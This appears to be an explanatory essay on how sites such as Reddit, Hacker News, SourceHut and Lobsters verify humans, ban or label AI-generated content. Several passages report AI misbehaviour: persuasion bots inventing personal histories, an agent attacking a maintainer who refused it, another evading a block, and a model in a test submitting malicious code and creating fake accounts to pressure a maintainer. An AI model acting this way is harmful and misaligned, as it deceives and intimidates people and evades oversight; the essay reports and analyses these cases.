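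Those multiples probably overstate the advantage. The human baseline includes members who write only a quick sentence, while every generated reply was a full attempt to persuade. Members also choose which posts to answer, so the comparison isn't between similar replies to the same posts. The gap between 17% and 18% suggests that guessing at a poster's background added little.

The accounts also invented personal histories, with different accounts claiming to be a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A delta from someone moved by such a story shows that the story was persuasive but does not show that the argument was sound. This is a serious problem for the proposal to judge content on its merits, because readers had counted the false experience as one of those merits.

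The researchers defended the deception by arguing that people would have behaved differently if they had known, and that the public needed to learn how persuasive AI could be. The moderators answered that their members had come to talk to people and had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and complained to the university, according to Administrata's *Reddit will tighten verification to keep out human-like AI bots*. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The moderators have the stronger case, since the researchers could have recruited volunteers who knew they might meet a chatbot, although that would have made the experiment less realistic.

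The researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted, so strictly speaking the accounts were not automated, and they would have passed a check for a human behind them. But a limit on the number of accounts per person would have hindered the researchers.

After Shambaugh's refusal, crabby-rathbun attacked him on a blog. TomWikiAssist also moved to a blog, and to Moltbook, after it was blocked. Refusing an agent may therefore expose the volunteer who signs the refusal to attack. Projects could reduce this risk by issuing refusals from a shared account.

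An AI agent can also pose as several people, so a maintainer can't assume that accounts taking the same side belong to different people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, described an example in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October 2026. During a test in July, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the test doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use do such things.

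### Reddit's policy of March 2026

In the weeks after the Zurich disclosure, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would work with outside services to verify that users were human. The detailed policy followed on 25 March 2026, under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) divides the policy into a label for permitted bots, removal of harmful ones, checks on suspicious accounts and better reporting tools.

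Reddit's label for bots reads [App]. Huffman said anyone who sees it will know they are "interacting with a machine, not a person", according to Social Media Today. From 31 March it appeared on account profiles in two versions, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Programs built with Reddit's own tools carry "Developer Platform App", and other registered or identified bots carry "App". Reddit notified the accounts it had already identified as bots and asked developers to register the rest. Developers who registered by the end of June could qualify for a payment for moving their bots to Reddit's own tools.

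Reddit requires much less of bot developers than Wikipedia does. A developer registers a bot, but no volunteers examine its task or watch a trial, and the label doesn't show that anyone has found the bot useful. Each community decides what to allow, which is probably the only workable arrangement for a site with more than 100,000 active communities, since no single group could judge what all of them want.

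Some accounts fit neither category. A moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for repetitive chores could still have their account labeled [App]. Huffman acknowledged the problem, and Reddit encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use. Wikipedia has long required bot operators to do this for the same reason.

Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day as bots or spam, often before any user has seen them. Reddit has long removed such accounts, so the figure isn't evidence of a surge. It also doesn't measure how many bots remain.

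Reddit asks accounts to verify that they are human only if they show signs of automation. Huffman described these requests as rare, and accounts that fail may be restricted. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit started with methods on the user's own device, such as passkeys and Apple's Face ID, and was only considering World ID, a service that scans people's eyes. Huffman called government IDs the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option. Reddit would use them only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

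The policy does not restrict generated text. Huffman called AI-assisted writing annoying but part of how people will communicate, and left communities to set their own rules about it. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into every thread complies with the sitewide policy, though they may break a subreddit's rules.

Users objected mainly to the risk of mistakes. One user said she lost her Instagram account after the site wrongly identified it as automated. She sent in videos of herself but didn't get the account back, and she found no human to appeal to. Others noticed that Reddit would treat informal comments calling someone a bot as a signal, so a group could accuse a member with unpopular views until Reddit demanded proof. Huffman's post gave no specific safeguard against this. Members of r/RealOrAI often mistook real items for AI, so sites should give readers' accusations little weight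 unless other evidence supports them.

Even rare checks can affect many people on a site as large as Reddit, which had 121.4 million daily active users at the end of 2025. If Reddit wrongly challenged one in a thousand of them, about 121,000 people would have to prove they were human. If 2% of those people couldn't complete the check, about 2,400 real members would face restrictions.

### The spam figures of July 2026

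In July, Reddit reported that its systems block 23 million views of spam a day and catch 25,000 spam items and nearly 2 million fake votes, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026). The systems check accounts for suspicious signals at sign-up and use language models to find coordinated behaviour that older systems missed.

The 23 million views and the 25,000 spam items may describe the same spam. That would be 920 views per item, which could be an estimate of how many people would have seen each one. Reddit also removes about four accounts for every spam item it catches, which fits its statement that it removes many accounts before they reach anyone.

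Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, interprets this figure as a significant increase in fake activity. Showing an increase would require an earlier figure measured in the same way. Huffman first disclosed the figure in June, as "up to 23 million", according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026).

Reddit also reported that users saw 20% less spam. 24matins gives this as a fall between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, whereas Hutchinson gives it as a fall over a year. The result covers only spam that Reddit eventually recognised. These figures leave out planted recommendations that pass as sincere, so users could have seen more of those while measured exposure fell.

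In October, Huffman announced that Reddit would begin requiring people to log in to read the site, starting with tests in some countries outside the United States. A main purpose is to stop unauthorised programs from copying posts, which they mostly do while logged out, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). The change may protect Reddit's data and advertising, but it does little about bots that post, because they already need accounts. Much of the inconvenience would fall on readers who arrive from a search engine.

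### What each check proves

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of matching cryptographic keys. The user's device keeps one key secret and gives the other to the site. At login, the site sends a random number, the user unlocks the device with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number with its secret key. The site can verify the signature but never receives the face or fingerprint.

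Passing this check shows that someone was probably present to unlock a device, but not that each account belongs to a different person, because one person can create passkeys for many accounts. Some password managers also store passkeys in software, and a determined operator could try to automate them. Passkeys are therefore a simple way to stop crude bots, but they would do little to stop a company with a few employees running many accounts.

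A personhood credential is meant to limit how many accounts each person can have. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives them a digital one. World ID makes this check by scanning the iris, the coloured part of the eye, with a device called an Orb. When a site asks for proof, the person's phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, like those Digg planned, to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

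The proof can also produce a code that is always the same for that person on that site but different on every other site. If the code already belongs to an account, the site can refuse to open a second one. Two sites that compare their codes can't tell that they share a member. As long as the issuer gives each person only one credential, the site can tell that its accounts belong to different people without learning who they are.

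| Check | What passing it shows | Can the site limit accounts per person? | Does it show who wrote the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey or Face ID | Someone probably unlocked a device | No | No |
| Personhood credential | Someone used a credential that an issuer gave to one person | Yes, if people can't obtain several | No |
| Identity papers | Someone presented an accepted document | Yes, if the checker can recognise repeated use | No |

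The last column is the same in every row because all three checks happen before or alongside the writing. A person can pass any of them, then open a chatbot in another window or hand the account to an agent. Repeating the check at random times would catch some unattended agents, but not one whose owner is nearby to touch a fingerprint sensor when asked.

For voting, it is more useful to limit each person to one account than to prove that a human cast each vote. Under that limit, an operator with 300 agents gets one vote, even if an agent casts it. Personhood credentials would therefore work far better against vote manipulation, which contributed to Digg's closure, than against generated comments.

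### Privacy, exclusion and rented accounts

Many people use Reddit because nobody there knows who they are. Huffman argues that pseudonyms make people safer and more honest, and members of communities about illness, abuse or debt would probably agree. Reddit plans to have outside companies check that users are human, so that Reddit never receives anyone's identity and the companies never learn anyone's username. The design is sensible, but users have to trust that both sides follow it because they can't check for themselves. Several users replied that they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory, however well it protected the data.

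Privacy also helps people who run bots. In 2025 Reddit let users hide their posting history, and moderators soon complained that bot farms were using the feature to conceal coordinated posting. One moderator proposed limiting the feature to accounts at least a year old, to make bot farms harder to run. Volunteer moderators, who know their communities best, can't examine a hidden history, though Reddit's automated systems still can.

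Each check also excludes some people. Those who share a phone or use a library computer may struggle with passkeys. An iris scan requires a visit to an Orb, which may be in another city, and some eye conditions prevent a scan. Refugees and homeless people often lack valid identity papers. A site can exclude fewer people by accepting several kinds of proof. But if one person can get a separate code from each kind, they can open more accounts with every kind the site adds.

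A reliable limit per person also makes mistakes more harmful. Today, someone Reddit wrongly bans can quietly open another account. If the site recognises the code from their credential, they cannot return until the ban ends. A site that adopts credentials therefore needs a better appeals process and bans that expire.

The weakest point may be that people can rent out their credentials. Suppose someone with no interest in Reddit rents a credential to a marketing company for $10 a month. Vendors advertise planted comments at $9.99 and upvotes at two cents, so the company could almost cover the rent with one comment but would have to sell 500 upvotes. The rent would hardly affect a seller of comments, but it could make selling votes unviable, because an account can vote only once on each post and 500 votes a month might attract attention.

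The risk of losing access would discourage regular members from lending their credentials, but it wouldn't deter the billions of people who never use the site. Issuers could require a new face or eye scan each time someone opens an account. A company borrowing credentials would then have to pay lenders more to be present for the scan, but an agent could still do the posting afterwards.

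## What happens when a site bans machine-generated content?

Account checks can't show who wrote a post, so some sites have banned machine-generated content. Even without a detector, a ban can discourage honest members from posting it and give moderators a stated reason to remove a post. It does much less to stop people who are willing to lie, and a broad ban can also exclude work that has nothing to do with AI. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the share of generated content on a site before and after a ban. The evidence mostly covers what each site forbids, how its moderators enforce the rule and how members reacted.

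### How Hacker News came to write its rule down

Hacker News barred generated comments long before ChatGPT, and dang wrote about the rule as early as 2020. For years, though, members could find it only in his replies to other members. In 2025 he explained that the rule wasn't in the published guidelines because it arguably followed from them already, the subject was changing quickly, and members were handling the problem well. In another comment that year, he wrote that many nuances were unsettled and that the moderators shouldn't be heavy-handed. He thought the site would be better off with a non-native speaker's original English than with a model's corrected version, but he didn't think a nervous newcomer could be expected to know this.

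embedding-shape, in *Ask HN*, asked in December 2025 whether the guidelines should forbid replies of the form "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said". A long-standing member, tptacek, answered that such replies already broke the rules. In tptacek's comparison, the guidelines are the site's constitution and the moderators' comments are its case law. Copying every precedent into the guidelines would make them too long for anyone to read, and members would argue over each word.

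embedding-shape was uneasy that people could learn of the rule only by breaking it or by watching someone else break it. Downvotes don't solve this, because they come without a reason. Another member, masfuerte, doubted that a written rule would help, since people who ignore heavy downvoting won't read the guidelines either. But al_borland had read them on joining and had changed how they commented as a result. Both are probably right about different people, and a written rule is mainly useful for newcomers who mean well.

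The moderators added the rule in March 2026. usefulposter linked to the new wording in *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, and within about a day the post had more than 4,100 points and nearly 1,600 comments. dang explained that the moderators list rules mostly to have a basis for explaining how people should use the site. They deliberately avoid making the rules precise, and applying them always involves judgment. A vague rule lets a moderator overlook a corrected spelling, but it also leaves careful members unsure what is allowed. When someone suggested adding a line saying that the guidelines are fuzzy, dang thought that people would forget such a general statement and that they learn more when a specific case comes up.

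Unwritten rules suit some sites better than others. Rust Blog's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) explains why the maintainers of the Rust programming language gave theirs up. Their moderators could cite a rule that let reviewers reject burdensome pull requests, but they enforced it inconsistently and had published nothing about AI. In practice, almost anything was acceptable unless it was "obviously horrible". The post argues that a project can no longer choose to have no policy, because without a public one, its moderators end up with a private list of notes. Hacker News could rely on precedent for longer, probably because the same two moderators set most of the precedents.

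### Should members judge a comment by its content?

TomWikiAssist's argument that contributions should be judged on their merits is also the main objection to the Hacker News rule. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN* argues that dismissing a good comment because a model helped with it is a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source. People already use search engines and spell-checkers before they post, and nobody minds if a friend proofreads. On this view, the problem is shallow, generic comments, which the site's other guidelines already discourage.

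That would be a strong reply to someone who thought generated comments must be wrong, but most defenders of the rule have a different reason. kelnos wants to read comments that came entirely from a person's brain, no matter how much effort someone put into prompting a model. This preference isn't a fallacy, because a site can exclude generated comments without judging their quality, as a chess club can bar computers without believing that they play badly.

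The argument is harder to settle when the aim of a discussion is to learn something. In a July 2026 thread that dang took part in, tlb suggested that anyone with questions about a generated article could paste it into a model and get answers in seconds. grayclhn, who reviews AI-written documents at work, replied that a model can almost never explain why the author didn't consider a similar idea. tripzilch argued that an odd design decision is worth discussing if a person made it, but not if a model did. heurist objected that this discounted the human work, because a person who keeps adding ideas ends up with something far from what a model would produce alone. tripzilch replied that even people who put a lot of time into a generated project tended to shrug when asked a deeper question about it, with rare exceptions. They disagreed partly about how rare those exceptions are, and neither had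 figures.

The clause on AI editing has the clearest downside. Under usefulposter's post, chrystianpl, who is dyslexic and speaks English as a second language, asked whether the rules now forbade using a model to fix grammar. chrystianpl believed that members had downvoted an earlier account's comments for their style. Someone replied by recommending an ordinary spell-checker and linking to a case in which most commenters had preferred a non-native speaker's own text to the polished version. yellowapple didn't believe those commenters, and said that after years of criticizing dyslexic writers' mistakes, people would now criticize the tool that prevents them.

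kelnos would make an exception for people who face a language barrier. dang (2026) kept the rule but rejected another member's suggestion that people should improve their English before showing their work. He said that the moderators were aiming for the most intellectually interesting site, and gave the example of a non-native speaker whose project had been the top thread a few days earlier. One success doesn't show how non-native speakers usually fare. Someone who posts in rough English, collects downvotes and leaves won't appear in any list of top threads.

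The best practical case for the clause came from johndough, who teaches at a university. Students who hand in generated work often say that they wrote it themselves and used AI only to translate it. Banning all use spares the teacher from arguing about this each time. It helps forum moderators in the same way, since "I only used it for grammar" is no longer a defence, but it hurts people who did use it only for grammar.

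### Can anyone enforce it?

Several members called the rule unenforceable. One of them, stalfie, predicted that it would lead only to paranoia and false accusations. bayindirh disagreed, arguing that people are learning to recognise generated text and that an official guideline would strengthen the deterrent. In tests, most people recognise generated text about as well as chance, which gives little support to bayindirh's first argument. The argument about deterrence is more plausible, because a rule deters people who expect to be caught or who don't want to break it, even if few offenders are found.

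Accusations were already a problem before the guideline. In the December thread, tptacek wrote that commenters were randomly accusing people of using AI, even when spelling errors showed that a person had written the comment. BeetleB wanted an explicit guideline against calling comments "AI slop" because the resulting arguments distract more than the comment does. Hacker News has long discouraged members from calling each other shills or bots, but the guideline against generated comments relies on members to notice them. Members can follow both rules by reporting suspicions privately to the moderators.

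In July 2026, members were already flagging generated articles that other members had linked to, although no guideline covered them. dang had compiled a list of readers' complaints to send to authors who asked why. He planned to have members give a reason when they flag something, with "I think it's genai" as one of the choices. When a member asked whether that would make generated articles a flaggable offence, dang answered that he didn't know for sure yet, but that it would follow from what he had said.

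dang also described a penalty that needs no moderator. Once an article sounds like a chatbot, many readers treat it as low-status writing, and an author can avoid the stigma by writing the article personally. Authors who naturally write in a style that chatbots also use don't have that option.

### A ban without any detection

SourceHut, a site that hosts software projects, adopted a much wider ban than Hacker News did and decided not to look for violations. After a similar host, Codeberg, announced limits on the use of language models in July 2026, SourceHut (2026) discussed the issue with its users, and its staff settled on terms that took effect for new projects on 10 September. The terms prohibit original content written with generative AI, including code, bug reports and emails. They also prohibit software that contains generative AI features or helps people use generative AI, even if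 a person wrote every line.

The word "original" is meant to allow copies of large projects with looser rules. A programmer can keep a personal copy of the Linux kernel on SourceHut, but the main Linux project couldn't use the site as its main host. SourceHut discourages but doesn't forbid private use, such as asking a model to review code or look for security holes, as long as a person writes what goes onto the site.

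SourceHut won't run detection software or search for hidden AI use. It already lets people choose what they pay according to their means, without asking for proof, and it likewise trusts them to be honest about AI use. It will suspend the account of anyone found to have lied about it. The staff will not punish past use, and they will act against users who harass people over it. Existing projects can stay if they stop using AI for new work. Those that want to keep using it should plan to move elsewhere, but there is no fixed deadline.

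Whether an honour system is good enough depends on what the ban is for. Suppose 100 people on a site use AI, and when the site bans it, 70 stop or leave and 30 carry on in secret. If the site wanted to save computing resources, the ban may have cut AI users' use of them by about 70% without any testing. But it does much less to assure readers that a person wrote what they are reading, because the remaining 30 are willing to lie and readers still can't tell who they are.

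Vibe-coded projects did strain SourceHut's resources. It reports that they tend to have larger codebases, change often and use a lot of automated build time, and that their makers often abandon them. Charges or usage limits could address this without a ban, but SourceHut's main reasons are political and ethical, including AI's energy use, its effects on workers and training on open-source code without regard to the licences. Judging projects by their content wouldn't address these objections, because an excellent program would have needed the same energy and training data.

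The ban's direct effect on the climate is probably tiny, because a developer who moves to GitHub and keeps using AI doesn't reduce AI's energy use. SourceHut calls the ban a small contribution, and it also wants to provide a place for people who share its concerns. The ban does fairly little harm to everyone else, since anyone can run SourceHut's software for free and people can export most of their data to another host. Losing access to a site where readers discover new projects would do them more harm.

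### The r/opensource ban of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, the moderator Wolvereness announced that r/opensource, Reddit's general community for open-source software, would bar every project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". Wolvereness wrote that AI in its current form was "incongruent to this open source community" (quoted in Velasco, 2026, *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English*).

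The same announcement set requirements unrelated to AI. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a project had to be at least a year old, be actively maintained, carry an approved open-source licence, and have an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. The poster's Reddit account also had to be a year old, with "significant Reddit contributions". The licence requirement and the minimum account age already existed, according to *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026). The moderators also stopped accepting typical student projects and requests for new contributors.

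These conditions suit volunteer moderators, who can check a project's age in seconds. A year-old program with several contributors is also unlikely to be something an agent produced in a few days. But the age test will exclude fewer vibe-coded projects as they get older, and one person can contribute to a project under several names. The conditions also exclude good work. A user called bikes-n-math had maintained a package for nine years without AI, and more than 300 people had starred it on GitHub. It no longer qualified because bikes-n-math was its only contributor.

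New projects need a community before they can post in a place where they might have found one. The subreddit also stopped accepting requests for contributors, so a solo maintainer couldn't use it to recruit the two people the rule required.

Moderators would permanently ban anyone who tried to post and then asked them for an exception. The announcement attributed this rule to an estimated 20 such messages a day. At three minutes each, they would take an hour of volunteer time daily, so the frustration is understandable. But the rules wrongly exclude some of the people who write in, and banning them removes the moderators' easiest way to discover mistakes. Registered nonprofits could ask in advance to be exempt from the project and account minimums, but solo maintainers could not.

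In their announcement, the moderators said they "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated" posts, so they told people who don't speak English to find another community. They added that such people couldn't check whether a translation was correct. The moderators were candid about the detection problem, but their solution burdens only people who don't speak English. Popular AI suggests that posters could include their original text or that moderators could ask for clarification. The original would let a bilingual reader check the translation, though a dishonest poster could have a model write the original too.

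ssddanbrown, another moderator of the subreddit, objected to the language rule and to how the announcement put it. He had learned of the changes through moderation notifications, and saw no sign that anyone had consulted the team. He also credited Wolvereness with doing most of the difficult moderation work. On 26 October he wrote that he was leaving, citing the growing dispute and the stress. If Wolvereness meant the rules to save volunteers' time, they had cost the subreddit a volunteer within two days.

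More than a dozen commenters asked whether the ban now covered the Linux kernel, because its creator, Linus Torvalds, uses AI in his work on it. Wolvereness later said that Linux would remain welcome and that incidental features such as automatic captions might be acceptable. When someone asked how moderators would distinguish vibe-coded projects from those that use a model to check for bugs, Wolvereness answered that there was no "objective" way to apply the policy. Such discretion favours famous projects, because moderators already know that Linux is worth discussing but have never heard of most small utilities.

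A follow-up post on 26 October promised adjustments, but by the next day the moderators had still not reconciled the announcement with their later exceptions, according to Popular AI. Critics had meanwhile set up at least two rival subreddits, r/TrueOpenSource and r/OpenSourceAIAllowed. Anyone can start a subreddit, so people can still post the banned projects elsewhere, but a new subreddit starts without the old one's readers.

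### How much a ban covers

Hacker News, r/opensource and SourceHut all have what people call an AI ban, but they treat the same behaviour differently.

| May a member… | Hacker News | r/opensource, as announced | SourceHut |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct their English with a model? | No, but moderators apply this cautiously | Unclear, and people who don't speak English may not post | No |
| show or host a vibe-coded program? | Yes | No | No |
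| have a model check code they wrote by hand? | Yes | Moderators decide | Yes, though SourceHut discourages it |
| show or host hand-written software with AI features? | Yes | No, with possible exceptions | No |

The rule in the last row is the easiest to enforce. A program's AI features are usually visible to anyone who tries it or reads its description, so a moderator doesn't have to guess how someone wrote the code. Bans on AI as a subject are easy to enforce for the same reason. In April 2026, the moderators of r/programming, which has 6.9 million members, banned posts about language models for a trial period of two to four weeks. Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content* reports that technical posts about other kinds of machine learning were still allowed, and that the subreddit had already banned generated posts for some time. The trial was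 meant to reduce hand-written posts about new models, which the earlier ban didn't cover.

A site can also ban a narrower set of projects. Ziggit, a forum for users of the Zig programming language, forbids projects that its moderators judge to be slop or vibe-coded, and asks members to flag suspected cases. Other projects that use AI can stay if they disclose it, according to Ziggit's *AI/LLM Policy Updates*, so a developer who had a model fix one bug can still post the project with a disclosure. Moderators must still decide how much of a program its developer understood or wrote, which they can hardly do from the finished code alone.

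### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, introduced the first well-known ban in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. Its moderators barred answers written with ChatGPT because they were easy to produce and looked good, but too many were wrong. Unlike Hacker News's goal of human conversation, this reason would no longer apply if models became reliable enough.

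Enforcing the ban caused the larger conflict. In mid-2023 many of the site's volunteer moderators went on strike after the company told them to stop removing most posts on suspicion of AI use. The company thought moderators were punishing too many innocent people, while the moderators thought the instructions left them unable to enforce the ban. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the strike to ambiguity in the AI policies and also mentions users who reported that moderators had wrongly deleted their answers. The ban stayed in place after the strike, although the company and the moderators disagreed about what evidence was enough to enforce it.

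A Wikipedia rule from August 2025 lets administrators delete an article without the usual discussion if it contains signs that nobody reviewed a model's output, such as a sentence addressed to the person who typed the prompt or references to works that don't exist. A volunteer can look up a reference and show the result to anyone who challenges the deletion, whereas a detector's score gives the author no specific evidence to dispute.

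The rule misses generated articles whose authors removed such traces. But an author who has checked every reference has already done some of the review the rule is meant to encourage. In 2026, Wikipedia's editors adopted the broader guideline proposed by Ilyas Lebleu, which bars people from using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for light copyediting and translation. Moderators of r/opensource had treated translation as impossible to tell apart from generation. Wikipedia can allow translation more easily because other editors can compare a translated article with the original.

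### Research on communities' rules

Bans were still rare on Reddit when researchers first counted them. *AI Rules?* (2024) analysed the published rules of more than 300,000 subreddits. Most had no rule about AI, although the number that did had more than doubled within a year. Such rules were more common in large subreddits and in those about art or celebrities, and they often concerned images. Communities usually justified them on grounds of quality and authenticity.

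Communities for social support were less likely to have an AI rule. The count of these rules is now mainly of historical interest because it predates coding agents that can fill a project page. It also left out unwritten rules. In 2025, for example, Hacker News's published guidelines had no AI rule, although the moderators had enforced one for years.

According to Pang and colleagues' summary, *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, an interview study of Reddit moderators from the same early period, found that they struggled to maintain quality with few detection tools. As the title suggests, the central weakness of every ban that relies on moderators to spot machine-generated posts is that they can't count the ones they miss.

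In a newer study of what members want, Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people, in English and Chinese, and interviewed 11 experienced users of sites such as Reddit, Stack Overflow and the Chinese question site Zhihu. The researchers speculate that more active participants favour stricter rules and labels, or even reject AI altogether, while less active ones prefer to let human and generated content compete. They recruited through forums, survey-exchange sites and flyers at their own institution, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of members would support a ban.

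If active users favor strict bans more than people who mostly read, consulting members through a discussion thread may overstate support for a ban. SourceHut found broad support for restrictions in its thread, but active users are the most likely to join such a thread. Moderators are even more active, so they may expect more support for a strict ban than they would find among people who mostly read. But active members write most of the posts and do the moderating, so a site could reasonably give their wishes more weight.

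### Why no one knows how well bans work

Total activity is a poor measure of a ban's success. Pang and colleagues report that new questions on Stack Overflow fell 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. The ban was in place for almost all of that time, but it applied to answers, and many people had begun to ask chatbots their questions, so we can't tell from these figures whether the site would have done better or worse without the ban. r/programming's trial was closer to an experiment, because the moderators intended to see how it affected the community, but it banned a subject rather than machine-generated content.

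A site could learn more by running a detector on old comments from before and after a ban. If the true share of generated comments fell from 6% to 4%, and the detector caught 85% of them while wrongly flagging 3% of human ones, the flagged share would fall from 7.9% to 6.3%. A sample of about 4,000 comments from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual significance level. Hacker News has far more comments than that both before and after March 2026, although many are too short for a detector to score well.

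A fall in the share of comments that a detector flags after a ban is hard to interpret, because members who still use AI have a reason to hide it. They might tell the model to write casually or retype its answer in their own words. The detector would then catch fewer of their comments, and the flagged share could drop even if the same number of people were using AI. Comparing the site with a similar one that has no ban would account for changes in the models, but not for members hiding their AI use. Researchers could also survey members anonymously about how they write their comments, since people who hide AI use from moderators may still admit it when nobody can trace the answer.

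## Do labels let readers choose what to see?

Labels let readers decide what to open, so they do less harm than bans to useful vibe-coded software and to people who used AI for only part of their work. But a label only helps if someone knows how the author made the post and is willing to say so. Readers may also assume that unlabeled work is human-made.

### Who applies a label, and what it does

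Ziggit asks authors to disclose AI use in the projects they show, because they know the most about how they made their work. The EA Forum now uses a detector to apply labels instead.

Readers can also report what they suspect. LinkedIn has added a button for reporting that a post "seems like AI slop", according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button*. The search engine Kagi accepts similar reports about web pages, images and videos and reviews each one, according to its help page, quoted in *Kagi is featuring a community-driven reporting system for AI-Slop*. Reports need some review, since members of r/RealOrAI called a third of real items AI. Codidact, a network of question-and-answer sites, added a "Generated by AI" flag that sends reports to moderators after a member complained in *Add new global flag reason* that typing out a reason for every report was tedious.

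The tool that made the work can also attach provenance data, a record of where the work came from. An image file can include this record. When text is pasted into a comment box, only the words are kept, so the record has to be a watermark in the wording.

Some labels, such as Reddit's [App] mark on bot accounts, only inform readers. Others let readers filter out generated posts, or lower a post's rank so that fewer people see it. Mistakes do more harm when labels are used for filtering or ranking. Readers who see a wrong label can read the post and object, but those who have filtered the post out can't notice the error.

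Labels are also hard to word. In *Ziggit and Large Language Models*, a moderator of the Zig forum opposed a disclosure rule partly because "used an LLM" could mean asking a chatbot one question, generating a few tests or vibe-coding the whole program. In *Policy on vibe coded nix tools?*, a member of the forum for NixOS, a version of Linux, proposed that authors also explain how they used the tools. People could then discuss what a rough prototype does without complaining about the quality of its code. A sentence such as "a model wrote the tests, and I have read all the code" would be far more useful than a tag, but a filter needs a yes or no.

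### Why Hacker News has resisted tags

Everyone on Hacker News sees the same front page, and many members want to keep it that way. In the February 2026 discussion of Show HN that dang took part in, tptacek wrote that avoiding silos was central to the site's ethos. In March, maxbond suggested that tags could give less popular subjects their own queues, but expected dang to reject the idea because it went against the site's philosophy.

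The member who proposed a separate "Vibe HN" wanted to remove an incentive as well as sort the posts. If generated projects couldn't reach the main front page, their makers would have less reason to flood the site. A tag alone wouldn't have this effect, because a tagged project could still reach the front page.

In July, a Hacker News member asked for a way to mark articles as AI-generated, possibly just with an indicator. The request, *Ask HN: Add flag for AI-generated articles*, had 1,102 points about three months later. dang replied that an indicator would amount to tagging, which the site had "always resisted", though he didn't rule it out. He did plan to add a step asking members why they flag a post, but the site didn't appear to have it by early December 2026.

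An indicator would let people who don't mind generated articles keep reading them, whereas a flag pushes the story down for everyone, whatever reason the member gives. Moderators could still use the reasons to see how often members flag stories because of AI, which would help them decide whether the site needs a tag.

Some readers already use filters that other people have built. unslop.news copies the front page and describes itself as "Hacker News with AI content removed". In September 2026, none of its top twenty titles were about AI, but two were for Show HN projects, and the list didn't show whether a model had written their code. histre automatically tags front-page stories by subject, and readers can click a tag to exclude that subject.

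Readers can use such filters without permission from Hacker News and without affecting anyone else's front page. The filters suit people who are tired of reading about AI. Since about one new title in seven contains the word "AI", even a crude filter could remove a lot of posts. But filtering by subject would also remove human-written essays about AI and miss generated essays about other subjects.

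### What happened to the vibecoding tag on Lobsters

Lobsters is an invitation-only site where programmers share and discuss links. Every story has subject tags, and readers can hide stories with tags they dislike, even without an account. One tag is "vibecoding".

On 22 January 2026, during the live session published as *I have wanted this for 25 years* (2026), the site's maintainer, pushcx, found that 434 people were hiding it, slightly more than the 412 hiding PHP, an old and often mocked programming language. The site had about 1,100 daily active users in mid-2025, according to *All roads that lead to Rome, not all clocks that lead to Rome* (2025). The 434 would be 39% of daily users if they all visited every day, but the true share is probably lower because some must visit less often or have left.

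This is good evidence that many people will use a filter if a site provides one, but weaker evidence that the filter improves what they read. Hundreds of people had hidden PHP stories, which seldom came up. pushcx couldn't remember the last one and guessed that it was two weeks old. The count also misses people who would like a filter but haven't set one. One viewer complained of having to squint at the tags to avoid clicking on vibecoding posts, then admitted, "i should really learn to use the filters".

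Filters also have to work on every page. In April, a user reported in *Filtered tags still show up on feed* (2026) that stories tagged "ai" and "vibecoding" still appeared in the weekly list of top stories. *Streaming*, the log kept by the maintainer, pushcx, records work in late May to apply the filters there. It also mentions an earlier repair to the site's news feed filters, which another change had broken.

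The meaning of the tag has caused more trouble than the software. Members who want to hide anything connected with AI have a reason to apply the tag as widely as possible. A critic on the forum for the Haskell programming language writes in *(Yet another) category suggestion* that Lobsters members tag stories only vaguely related to language models. The tag is then useless to people who want to read about AI coding, because it also brings up stories that only mention the subject in passing. Readers who hide the tag miss stories they might have liked.

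Yet some people who hide the tag still see more about AI than they want. A viewer of the January session had hidden "vibecoding" but still saw stories about language models. Hiding the broader "ai" tag would have removed those, but also stories about older kinds of AI research, which the viewer enjoyed. pushcx was reluctant to split that tag because a person submitting a story should be able to tell within two seconds which tag applies. That is a sensible test for any label that authors must choose themselves.

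In February 2026, a member's post, *Proposal* (2026), suggested adding "AI generated" as a reason for flagging text or code that a model had mostly expanded from a prompt. Members were already flagging such posts as spam, which confused people who didn't recognise generated text and saw no advertising in it. The new flag would mark how a post was made, so the vibecoding tag could return to marking stories about programming with AI. This would make the tag more useful, but the flag would depend on members recognising machine-written text, which they usually do poorly.

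The tag also hasn't prevented arguments. From May through July 2025, members flagged 7.4% of comments on stories tagged "vibecoding", compared with 4.3% across the site. The subject may attract more arguments, and the site has no figures for the same stories without a tag. Still, people who had hidden the tag were unlikely to be in those threads, so many of the people arguing had chosen to read about vibe coding.

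The Haskell forum's moderators plan to give people who show vibe-coded tools a reason to label them. Posts about language models will have to carry a tag, so that readers can ignore them. In return, moderators will be stricter about general criticism of AI use under that tag, and people can argue about it in a separate topic.

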